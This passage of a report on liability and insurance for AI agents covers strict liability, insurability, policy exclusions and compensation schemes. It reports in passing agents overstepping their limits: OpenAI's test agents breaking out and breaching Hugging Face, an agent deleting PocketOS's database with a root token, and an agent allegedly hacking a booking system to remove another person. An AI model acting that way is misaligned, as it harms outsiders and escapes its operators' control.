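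The third argument for strict liability is that developers know more about their systems than judges or regulators do, so the law should make them pay for the harm and let them choose the precautions. Developers do know more about most technical questions, but they may still not know enough. OpenAI misjudged the chance that its agents would escape, and a developer that underestimates a risk will also underestimate the damages it might have to pay.

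His fourth premise, that the law already has a suitable category, is the most open to challenge. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Coding agents do not meet the second condition because thousands of businesses use them. So far they do not meet the first either, since the documented harm has mostly been to data. The catastrophes that concern Weil would involve physical harm, but a court would need evidence that the risk was already highly significant. He has a better case for applying the category to tests in which a company tells agents to hack and turns off their safeguards, because few companies do this, though the harm to outsiders so far has not been physical.

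Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. The older Second Restatement supports his prediction, because it tells courts to consider whether an activity's value to the community outweighs its dangers. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need legislation. Weil also proposes punitive damages in smaller cases to deal with catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

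### What strict liability changes

The economic argument depends on the difference between how carefully a company does something and whether it does it at all, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a firm could earn $20 million by releasing an agent. Without special care, the expected harm to outsiders would be $40 million. Care would cost the firm $10 million and reduce the expected harm to $15 million. Assume for now that nobody else benefits and that courts award damages equal to the full harm. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

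| Firm's choice | Firm, under negligence | Firm, under strict liability | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with care | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 − 15 = −5 | −5 |
| Release without care | 20 − 40 = −20 | 20 − 40 = −20 | −20 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Negligence and strict liability both give the firm a good reason to take care if it releases the agent, because spending $10 million prevents $25 million of expected harm. Under negligence, though, the careful firm owes nothing for the remaining $15 million, so it releases the agent and makes a $10 million profit, leaving society $5 million worse off. Under strict liability the firm would lose $5 million, so it doesn't release the agent.

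In this example strict liability gives the better result only if the firm expects to pay for more than two thirds of the harm. If courts awarded only 60% of it because the rest was purely financial, the careful firm would expect to pay $9 million instead of $15 million. It would then make $1 million by releasing the agent, and society would still lose $5 million. Strict liability that excluded purely financial losses, as the EU directive does, would therefore have little effect on firms whose agents mostly cause such losses.

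### Herbosch's case for ordinary product law

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks agents are closer to ordinary products than most commentators assume. Manufacturers of ordinary products can't predict every failure either, but they can test their products and guard against known dangers. Developers choose an agent's training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually reduce the risk most cheaply, and they can spread the cost through their prices. He therefore agrees with Weil that developers should carry most of the responsibility, but he would achieve this through limited changes to existing law.

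Herbosch's most important change would treat flawed or biased training data as the equivalent of a manufacturing defect, making the developer strictly liable for the resulting harm. Courts usually treat an AI system's mistakes as design defects, because they come from training rather than from a faulty part. One objection is that manufacturing defects normally affect only some copies of a product, whereas bad data affects every copy of a model. Herbosch could reply that bad data, like a bad batch of steel, is a flaw in what went into the product, even if the developer designed the model well. It would still be hard to separate data flaws from other causes. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and a court would have to decide whether that behaviour came from the data, the way the model was rewarded in training, or the test itself.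 Only a flaw in the data would clearly bring strict liability under his proposal.

Herbosch suggests borrowing the loss-of-chance rule from medical malpractice for cases where the cause is uncertain. When a doctor fails to treat a patient who might not have recovered anyway, some courts award damages in proportion to the lost chance of recovery. Suppose an operator negligently turned off a monitor that would have had a 40% chance of stopping an agent from deleting a $50,000 database. Under the usual test, the owner would recover nothing because the deletion would probably have happened anyway, but under loss of chance the owner would recover $20,000.

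Herbosch's argument is strongest for users, such as a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. Making only the developer pay would give the doctor little reason to check the results, and could discourage developers from selling imperfect tools that careful users would find useful. The argument does not apply to third parties, such as the florist whose records an agent deleted, because they never chose to rely on the agent.

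Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), covers only existing and foreseeable "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks without general intelligence. He wrote it before the breaches of July 2026 and acknowledges that rapid progress may require more fundamental reform. A general-purpose agent that can write code, book travel and break into computers does not fit easily within his definition of weak AI. His proposals are therefore more persuasive for a customer-service agent or a medical tool than for the models that attacked Hugging Face.

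### Lost benefits and small firms

Herbosch also makes the main economic objection to strict liability, that AI can benefit people who never pay for it. Early self-driving cars, for example, may help their makers build safer ones that later protect other road users. Suppose the agent in the worked example would bring $8 million of benefits to such people. A careful release would now leave society $3 million better off, but under strict liability the firm would still expect to lose $5 million and would not release the agent. A negligence rule would give the better result.

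This is a good objection, but it depends on the size of the outside benefit, which is hard to measure and has to exceed $5 million in the example. Developers also have an obvious interest in overestimating it. Even a large benefit doesn't mean that the victims should pay for it. A government could give the firm a $6 million subsidy and keep strict liability. The firm would make $1 million, the victims would receive full compensation, and the public would pay for the benefit it received. Herbosch accepts that society should sometimes bear part of the risk. Subsidies have problems too, because officials would have to decide which agents deserved them.

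Critics also worry that strict liability would drive out small companies. Some of its costs, such as legal advice and record-keeping, do not rise in proportion to sales. If they came to $1 million a year, a firm with 100,000 customers would need to charge each an extra $10, while a firm with 1,000 customers would need to charge each an extra $1,000. But negligence is expensive for small firms too. Although the victim has to prove carelessness, the firm still has to pay lawyers and experts to defend its precautions, perhaps against a much richer opponent. Strict liability makes that dispute unnecessary. It is also less of a deterrent than critics suggest to a firm that couldn't pay a large award anyway.

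Lawmakers can protect small firms without leaving victims to bear the loss. The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026), published in July, would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) as the manufacturer and void contracts between businesses that shift the developer's liability onto others. The EU directive lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small company whose software it uses, but the victim can still sue either company.

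### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Someone harmed by an agent built on such a model may be unable to find whoever ran the agent. The developer may be easy to identify, but it can't switch off copies on other people's computers or make their owners install a safer version, so it has to take most of its precautions before release.

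The EU directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a program on a website is not liable for it. But if a company builds a commercial agent on the volunteer's program, the company is liable as manufacturer for defects in the whole agent, including the part it got for free. Clara would therefore have someone to sue if she had bought her photo-sorting agent from a company, but not if she had downloaded a hobbyist's free one. The hardest cases involve AI companies that give away a model to attract customers to their paid services. They will argue that the release was not commercial, and courts will have to decide.

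Strict liability for every open release would give victims someone to sue, but it might also persuade developers to stop publishing their models. Researchers could then no longer examine them, and small businesses would have to buy access from a few large companies. The worked example at first left out these benefits to others, which may be greater for open models because anyone can use them without paying the developer. The dangers may also be greater, since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards.

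One compromise would make the developer strictly liable for harm from the model as released, but not for harm that arose because somebody had changed it. The Future of Life Institute's bill comes close to this. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model "substantially and unforeseeably". But any developer can now foresee that someone will remove the safeguards from an open model, so on a literal reading the developer would remain liable when someone did. A legislature that wanted to preserve open release would need a narrower rule.

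### Dividing the loss

When several companies contributed to a harm, each wants the others to pay. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. A cloud company that hosts the model may also be responsible in some cases.

Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person to make room. Under Herbosch's approach, the man's share of the blame would depend on what he knew. If he had only asked for a place, he had little reason to expect a hack, and the developer should be held responsible. If he had seen the agent break into systems before and used it again, he would deserve some of the blame. In either case, the person who lost the place would have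 trouble suing anybody, because missing a class is neither an injury nor property damage.

Many proposals use joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any responsible party and leaves the parties to settle their shares among themselves. Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of damage, and a court finds the developer 30% responsible and the operator 70%. If the operator has gone bankrupt, the developer pays the whole $100,000, including the operator's share. If each party owed only its own share, the victim would get $30,000. The EU directive makes companies jointly and severally liable, and the Future of Life Institute's and Blackburn's proposals would do so in some circumstances.

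Developers can reasonably object that strict liability would make them pay for operators' mistakes, such as giving an agent a credential it didn't need. But a developer can choose its customers, require them to carry insurance and write repayment terms into its contracts, while the person harmed usually can't. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, because their developers often have no contract with the people who use them.

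Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, operators would be liable if they had substantially modified the system without the developer's permission or had intentionally misused it. Otherwise an operator could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. This would protect a shop that uses an agent as its developer intended, and would usually direct the claim to a company that can pay. But giving an agent too powerful a credential might not count as modification or misuse. If it doesn't, PocketOS and Cursor could both avoid liability under the bill for leaving the root token within the agent's reach, even though either might have prevented the deletion more easily than Anthropic could.

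## Insurance: which agent losses can be covered

A company like PocketOS could recover its losses from a deleted database without suing anyone if it had first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others, so it matters more to companies like Cursor and Anthropic. Insurers can sell either kind profitably only for some risks.

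### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer looks for many policyholders who can't cause a loss whenever they like. Their losses should be independent of one another and limited in size, with odds the insurer can estimate. House fires mostly meet these conditions, but war doesn't because one war can destroy thousands of houses at once.

Independence is the condition for insurability that agent losses meet least well. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 policyholders will claim, and the total will be about $10 million, give or take $1 million. Suppose instead that the 10,000 businesses run their agents on the same model, and that the only risk is a flaw that would cause each of them a $100,000 loss at the same time. If the flaw has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the average yearly cost is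 still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the flaw appears.

With independent losses, an insurer that had $13 million available could pay every claim in almost any year. With the shared flaw, it would need $1 billion. If investors want 10% a year on the money they put at risk, the extra capital adds about $30 to each policy when losses are independent and $9,900 when the flaw is shared. Before overheads, the premium rises from about $1,030 to $10,900, and few businesses would pay that to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100,000.

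Losses in real portfolios are neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) models a mixture of ordinary years, when losses are independent, and rare years with a common failure. If the failure has probability q, the variance of the average loss per policy falls towards q(1 − q)(B − A)² as the insurer sells more policies, where A is the average loss per policy in an ordinary year and B is the average in a bad one. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of appearing and would hit one policyholder in ten, with A at $1,000 and B at $10,000. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy then cannot fall below about $900, however many policies the insurer sells. Without the common flaw, it would be about $100 with 10,000 policies and $3 with 10 million.

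Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for the models on which businesses build agents. The co-authors work at insurers, universities and AI companies, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is in the business of insuring agents. As reasons for calm, they note that developers patch flaws quickly, many keep a second provider in reserve, and no common failure has yet caused a major loss. A second provider helps during an outage, but it can't restore records that an agent has already deleted.

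Insurers usually estimate odds from past claims, but Xu and colleagues point out that AI agents have no body of settled claims. As a rough substitute, Trout and colleagues compare an index of publicly known AI incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, with an index of usage, which grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over that period, though Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months, so an agent could be handling tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Missing data alone does not make a risk uninsurable. Early nuclear insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that estimate to be the right order of magnitude, but reactors changed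 much more slowly than agents do.

Insurers can control the size of losses more easily, because they can set a limit on each policy. Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt C$812.02 for its chatbot's mistake, while Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A $1 million limit would make either risk manageable for the insurer, but the policyholder would bear any loss above the limit, or the victim would if the policyholder couldn't pay.

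When an agent causes a loss by acting without instructions, the loss is an accident from the policyholder's point of view. But the policyholder chooses the agent's permissions, and a firm that expects its insurer to pay may be less careful about leaving a root token within the agent's reach. Insurers call this problem moral hazard. One answer is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. The firms with the most dangerous agents may also be the keenest to buy cover, and insurers may not be able to identify them. Trout and colleagues note that nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different questions and different people, so the gap is only weak evidence that insurers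 are too trusting.

By these tests, an ordinary mistake by one company's agent is a reasonable risk to insure, but a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use is a bad risk unless the insurer limits its total exposure.

### The standard exclusions

Most insurers have taken on agent risk without deciding to. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk came from policies that did not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. They collect no extra premium for it, and many are now removing it.

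The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the policy forms that most US insurers use, published optional exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Three of them apply to the policies that businesses buy to cover claims for injury and damage.

| Form | Policy it changes | What the insurer no longer covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A warehouse's agent moves a forklift into a visitor |
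| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation | A shop's agent publishes a false accusation against a rival |
| CG 35 08 | Products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage | A builder's agent gets a measurement wrong, and a wall collapses after the job is over |

All three forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the one-page text of CG 40 48, defines this as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. The other two forms use the same definition, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces.

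All the examples concern things an AI system writes or draws, so a policyholder could argue that the exclusions do not reach an agent that acts. Courts usually read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguity against the insurer. But the definition depends on what the system can do, whatever it did in the particular case. The warehouse agent can write text and code if a language model runs it, so it fits the definition even when the harm comes from a forklift, and the insurer has the better argument. Trout and colleagues criticise the definition for this breadth, since it groups systems that only return content with agents that carry out plans. As of July 2026 no leading court case had interpreted the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

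The words "arising out of" also extend the exclusions to jobs where AI played only a small part. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

Rosanes also reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, reviewed state filings and by 31 July 2026 had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The review counted insurers' filings to use exclusions, not the customers whose policies contain them. Joe Lam of ISO's parent company, Verisk, helped write the forms and told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

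The ISO forms would have made little difference to coverage of the 2026 incidents. Standard general liability policies mainly cover physical injury and damage to tangible property, and the usual form excludes electronic data from that category. PocketOS' customers, for example, would have had trouble claiming under such a policy even without an AI exclusion.

Exclusions in other kinds of policy matter more for agents. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays when a business's mistake costs somebody else money, which is closer to what happened at PocketOS. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an exclusion for E&O policies and for policies that protect directors and officers. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026), the exclusion bars claims that arise from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development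 of AI. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which clearly includes agents. Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions.

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that insurers might otherwise refuse some customers altogether. A café that uses AI to write its menus is better off with fire and injury cover that excludes AI than with no cover. This defence is weaker when customers can't buy the excluded cover separately. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance, but Trades Coverage found no state-licensed insurer offering contractors a comparable product for AI.

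### Specialist policies

A few insurers sell cover for AI risks. Some add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit than the rest of it, and others sell it separately. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Cowbell, a US insurer, has designed a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy applies when there is an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without an approval it needed, exposing data or producing inaccurate or unsafe output. The policy can pay for response costs, misdirected transactions and runaway AI usage charges,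 as well as claims by others for injury, property damage or discrimination.

The trigger includes errors as well as unauthorised acts, so a policyholder would not have to prove whether an event was a control incident or a malfunction. That would help a business in PocketOS' position. Coverage is less certain for the looping agent that bought a thousand chairs, because the purchases went to the right seller and a court might not call them misdirected.

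Insurers often test the system before selling a specialist policy, and they commonly exclude losses from a failure of the underlying model, because such a failure could hit thousands of customers at once. The exclusion protects the insurer against the $1 billion year but may also remove much of what the customer wanted to insure. At PocketOS, the agent misread its task because of a failure in the model, but the companies using it had also mistakenly left a root token within its reach. To apply the exclusion fairly, a claims adjuster would have to decide which of the two caused the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same instructions on the bare model to see whether it makes the same error, but this works only if the customer kept detailed logs.

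The largest developers can't buy enough cover at any price. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars' worth, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. That forecast is ambitious, since the current limit of about $50 million would have to grow at least twentyfold in four years.

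### One breach under two policies

The Hugging Face breach shows how far ordinary policies cover agent losses. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a British law firm that acts in insurance disputes, considers the victim's insurance first and then the operator's.

A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whether the intruder is a person or a program. Most policies now exclude attacks by states, but exclusions for AI were not yet common in cyber policies when Stewarts wrote in December 2026. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore probably claim for investigation, data restoration and lost income. If these losses came to $400,000 and the policy had a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer would pay $350,000.

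The victim's insurer could then sue OpenAI in its customer's place, a right called subrogation. It would face the same obstacles as the customer, including the limits on claims for purely financial loss. If the suit failed, the insurer would bear most of the cost of a breach by OpenAI's agents, and would probably recover it through higher premiums for companies uninvolved in the breach.

PocketOS might have more trouble claiming under the same policy. The agent that erased its database had a valid credential, so the insurer could argue that nobody had gained unauthorised access. PocketOS would need a policy that also covered system failures or errors by its own staff and tools.

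The operator's position is weaker still, because its own cyber policy would not automatically cover an attack on somebody else. Stewarts thinks the policy might apply if it covers "system failure", but such a failure would be hard to establish when the agent was acting outside the operator's systems. An E&O policy generally requires the victim to allege a wrongful act by the operator. Hugging Face could allege that OpenAI failed to monitor its tests, so an E&O policy might apply if its other terms allowed it.

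Insurers may also dispute intent, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder caused deliberately. An insurer should not succeed by pointing out that one of OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as possibly unauthorised. The exclusion depends on what OpenAI's staff intended, and they learned of the breach only afterwards.

Under a strict liability law like the proposed CLAIM Act, a developer could owe damages even though it had done nothing wrong, and an insurer whose policy covers only wrongful acts might refuse to pay. Lawmakers who wanted insurance to support strict liability would have to check that the policies on sale covered it.

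### Putting a price on an agent

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the yearly premium. It multiplies the average cost of a failure by the chance of failure per task and the number of tasks. It then adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the danger of shared flaws, and divides by one minus the insurer's profit margin. The following example uses invented figures for an agent that handles records at a financial firm.

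| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a failure | $100,000 | |
| Chance of failure per task | 1 in 500,000 | $0.20 per task |
| Tasks in a year | 100,000 | $20,000 |
| The agent asks before deleting anything | × 0.75 | $15,000 |
| Financial firm | × 1.2 | $18,000 |
| Allowance for shared flaws | × 1.25 | $22,500 |
| Profit margin of 10% | ÷ 0.9 | $25,000 |

Without past claims, insurers need another way to estimate how likely an agent is to fail. Trout and colleagues suggest testing the agent on realistic tasks to see how often it fails, and having experts attack it to see how bad a failure could be. They compare the attacks to crash tests for cars.

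Testing works better for common errors than for rare disasters. If the agent completed 100,000 test tasks without a failure, the insurer could be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about once in 33,000 tasks. At that rate the premium would be $375,000, not $25,000. To tell which premium is appropriate, the insurer would need millions of test runs or additional evidence, such as insurance claims involving similar agents. The allowance for shared flaws is even harder to test, and Trout and colleagues call it the most uncertain term in the formula.

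Xu and colleagues price each job separately. They argue that a model has no single level of risk, because the same action can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank. Their unit is one task by one customer, together with the trace, the record of what the agent did. The expected claim is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the chance of a claim, v reflects how clearly the records tie the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the policy limit, and E means the average over possible losses.

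Suppose an agent moving a $50,000 database has a 1% chance of destroying it. With a $5,000 deductible, a $100,000 limit, a 10% customer share and a v of 0.8, the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $45,000, or $324. A 20% margin for overheads raises this to $389. The insurer also charges 5% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is $6,480 here, adding another $324. The customer therefore pays a premium of $713.

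The same numbers show when a human should check the job. If an engineer could do the check for $200 and prevent nine out of ten failures, it would avoid $292 of expected claims and would be worth doing. The check would not be worth doing for a database worth $10,000.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs. When every customer of a product paid the same price, premiums differed from the expected claim by $17,700 on average. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Basing prices on the customer, task and trace reduced the average error to $569. The researchers also examined 1,000 real records of coding agents and found that intervening when the trace looked dangerous reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

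These results are promising but partly circular. The researchers generated the "true" losses from their own rules, which used the same information about customers and traces as the prices did, so a close match was likely. Experts reviewed 300 of the loss labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which shows that the rules are sensible but not that real claims would follow them. On a further 5,000 coding records, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a fixed job and restricted permissions, which would exclude OpenAI's hacking agents, because a general-purpose agent does not build up a history of comparable tasks.

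### Insurers as private regulators

Because an insurer pays for its customers' accidents, it has a reason to prevent them. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known version of this argument in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Insurers see losses across many companies, so they can learn which precautions work. They can refuse careless customers, charge careful ones less, and inspect customers during the policy. Unlike a regulator, an insurer that sets bad rules loses money because claims rise or customers leave.

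There is some historical evidence that insurers can improve safety. Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark later became a common condition for insurance. Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s eventually led American insurers and anaesthetists to pool and study past claims, and doctors who followed the resulting advice received discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though this was partly due to better equipment introduced in the same period.

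Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less to make customers safer than advocates of regulation by insurance suggest. An insurer can profit from a dangerous customer by charging more, without making the customer safer. Inspections cost money and annoy customers, who can move to a less demanding competitor. When one insurer discovers a useful precaution, its rivals can copy it for free, so each has little reason to pay for the research.

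Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents, and the evidence on whether it reduces losses is mixed. For years cyber insurers relied on yearly questionnaires and kept their loss data to themselves, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt whether insurers made customers more secure. But insurers later began to require precautions such as a second login step. In a German survey, losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Companies that buy insurance may already be more careful, so the survey does not prove that insurers caused the difference.

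An insurer of AI agents has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to pay for. That excludes harm for which nobody can recover money, such as the PocketOS traveller's lost day of business, and losses above the policy limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether an agent causes $50 million of damage or $5 billion, so it would spend nothing extra to prevent the larger loss. Insurers may also reduce what others learn from an incident if their lawyers advise customers to keep damaging findings secret, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this has happened with cyberattacks. Insurers could therefore become useful regulators of routine business agents, especially if they test systems before covering them, but they are much less suited to regulating the developers of the most powerful models.

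### Making insurance compulsory

Many countries require drivers to carry liability insurance, partly because a driver who injures someone may have no money. The same reasoning applies to small companies that run powerful agents. Suppose a firm has $1 million, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only $10,000. A $50,000 safeguard that halved the risk for a year would prevent $100,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $5,000, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it. If the law required $20 million of cover, the premium would be at least $200,000. An insurer that could verify the safeguard would reduce the premium by about $100,000, and the firm would install it.

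Compulsory cover would also bring in careful companies that might otherwise go without, making it easier for insurers to spread the cost of losses. US states made workplace accident insurance compulsory in the early 1900s, and Trout and colleagues report that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' engineers inspected factories. Better machinery also contributed. Nuclear operators must also carry private insurance, now about $500 million, with industry and government funds available for losses above that amount.

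The main objection to compulsory insurance is that it gives insurers a veto. If Congress required developers to carry $10 billion of cover today, none could comply, because nobody sells it, and the law would amount to a ban on developing large models. A much lower requirement would leave the worst harms uncovered. Insurers could also technically satisfy the law with policies that excluded most of what agents do. Compulsory insurance can make careful firms less careful. A company that can afford to pay damages already has a reason to avoid them, and that reason weakens if an insurer pays instead and can't see how the company runs its agents. A requirement does nothing about people who run agents anonymously, since they won't buy a policy.

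These objections are reasons to narrow an insurance requirement but not to abandon it. A narrow requirement would suit businesses whose agents can move other people's money, change their records or control machines near them, with minimum cover well below the $50 million that insurers already offer. The law should stop insurers from refusing to pay a victim because the agent acted without instructions or because the fault lay in the underlying model. The British scheme for self-driving vehicles, under which the insurer pays the victim first, is a partial precedent. Insurers would then have to cover some of the risk from flaws shared by many agents, which they now exclude, so the minimum should start low and rise as they collect claims data. For developers of the largest models, a requirement would make sense only as the first layer of a larger arrangement, because private insurers can't cover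 losses above that layer.

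## Compensation when the responsible party cannot pay or cannot be found

Compulsory insurance would still leave some victims unpaid, because some losses will exceed the policy limit and some agents will belong to people who are uninsured or cannot be traced. Lawmakers have created compensation schemes for similar problems with nuclear accidents, terrorism, vaccine injuries, oil spills and hit-and-run drivers, and most proposals for AI adapt one of them. Ideally a scheme would pay victims and also give firms that create the risk a reason to be careful, but few do both.

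### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof when it doesn't have enough money to pay the damages a court would award. The $1 million firm that had no financial reason to buy a safeguard was judgment-proof, and much richer companies can be too. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs an agent that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm expects to pay only $1 million, so it will spend too little on precautions.

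The firm has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster, because once the damages are enough to bankrupt it, any further harm costs it nothing. Suppose a faster way of shutting the agent down would reduce the harm from $10 billion to $2 billion. Outsiders' expected loss would fall by $8 million a year, but the firm would go bankrupt either way, so it would save nothing. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI disaster that kills a million people.

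A small firm can be unable to pay for the harm it causes even without a catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) observes that start-ups selling AI legal help can serve thousands of people cheaply, but may be unable to pay even a fraction of the damages if the software repeats one mistake for all of them. If a start-up with $2 million gave 5,000 customers the same bad advice and each lost $4,000, it would owe $20 million and could pay 10 cents on the dollar.

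There is good evidence that companies behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) cites several studies of environmental liability, including Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which examined a Texas law requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental costs. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes also improved. Some of the firms that left had apparently stayed in business only because others would pay for the damage. The simple model probably exaggerates the problem, though, because managers also lose their jobs and reputations when a company fails.

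### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Courts usually award punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation for the victim's loss, to punish bad conduct. Weil would use them to make developers pay for risks too large to insure. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that suggested the harm could have been far worse, the court would add a share of the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen.

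In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil gives the example of a system that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people when its developer released it. The expected toll is 100 deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use. If the developer could expect 20 lawsuits over smaller harms from the same weakness, each award would include an extra $50 million.

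The same method could correct the incentives of the $1 billion firm, which expects to pay $9 million a year less than the harm it risks. If its agent also caused three small incidents a year, each costing the victims $100,000, adding $3 million to each award would close the gap. American courts can't currently do this, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness and the Constitution limits their size. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will be acceptable. At nine times the loss, punitive damages in the three cases would add only $2.7 million a year, leaving a gap of $6.3 million.

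Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that small incidents resembling the disaster may be hard to find, that courts' estimates of the risk would vary widely, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making their systems safer. Weil replies to the second point that juries don't need to be precise, provided they don't consistently err in the same direction. That is right about incentives, but accuracy on average would do little for a company ordered to pay one enormous, mistaken award.

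In a post for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Weil also accepts that liability deals poorly with disasters that are unlikely to produce smaller incidents first. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small incidents without making the disaster much less likely. He would therefore give the most weight, in setting the award, to how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. An agent that broke out of a test and into a company's servers would bring a large award, because better containment would help prevent both harms, while a chatbot that misquoted an air fare would bring almost none. The rule is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another number that nobody can measure.

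Even if the method worked perfectly, the extra money would go to victims of the small incidents, and victims of the disaster would still get only what the bankrupt company had left.

### The nuclear pool and its AI versions

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident and arranges in advance where the money will come from.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate size |
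|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the reactor that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all large US reactors, after the accident | Up to $166 million per reactor, or about $15.8 billion altogether |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically, though Congress has undertaken to consider further help | No fixed sum |

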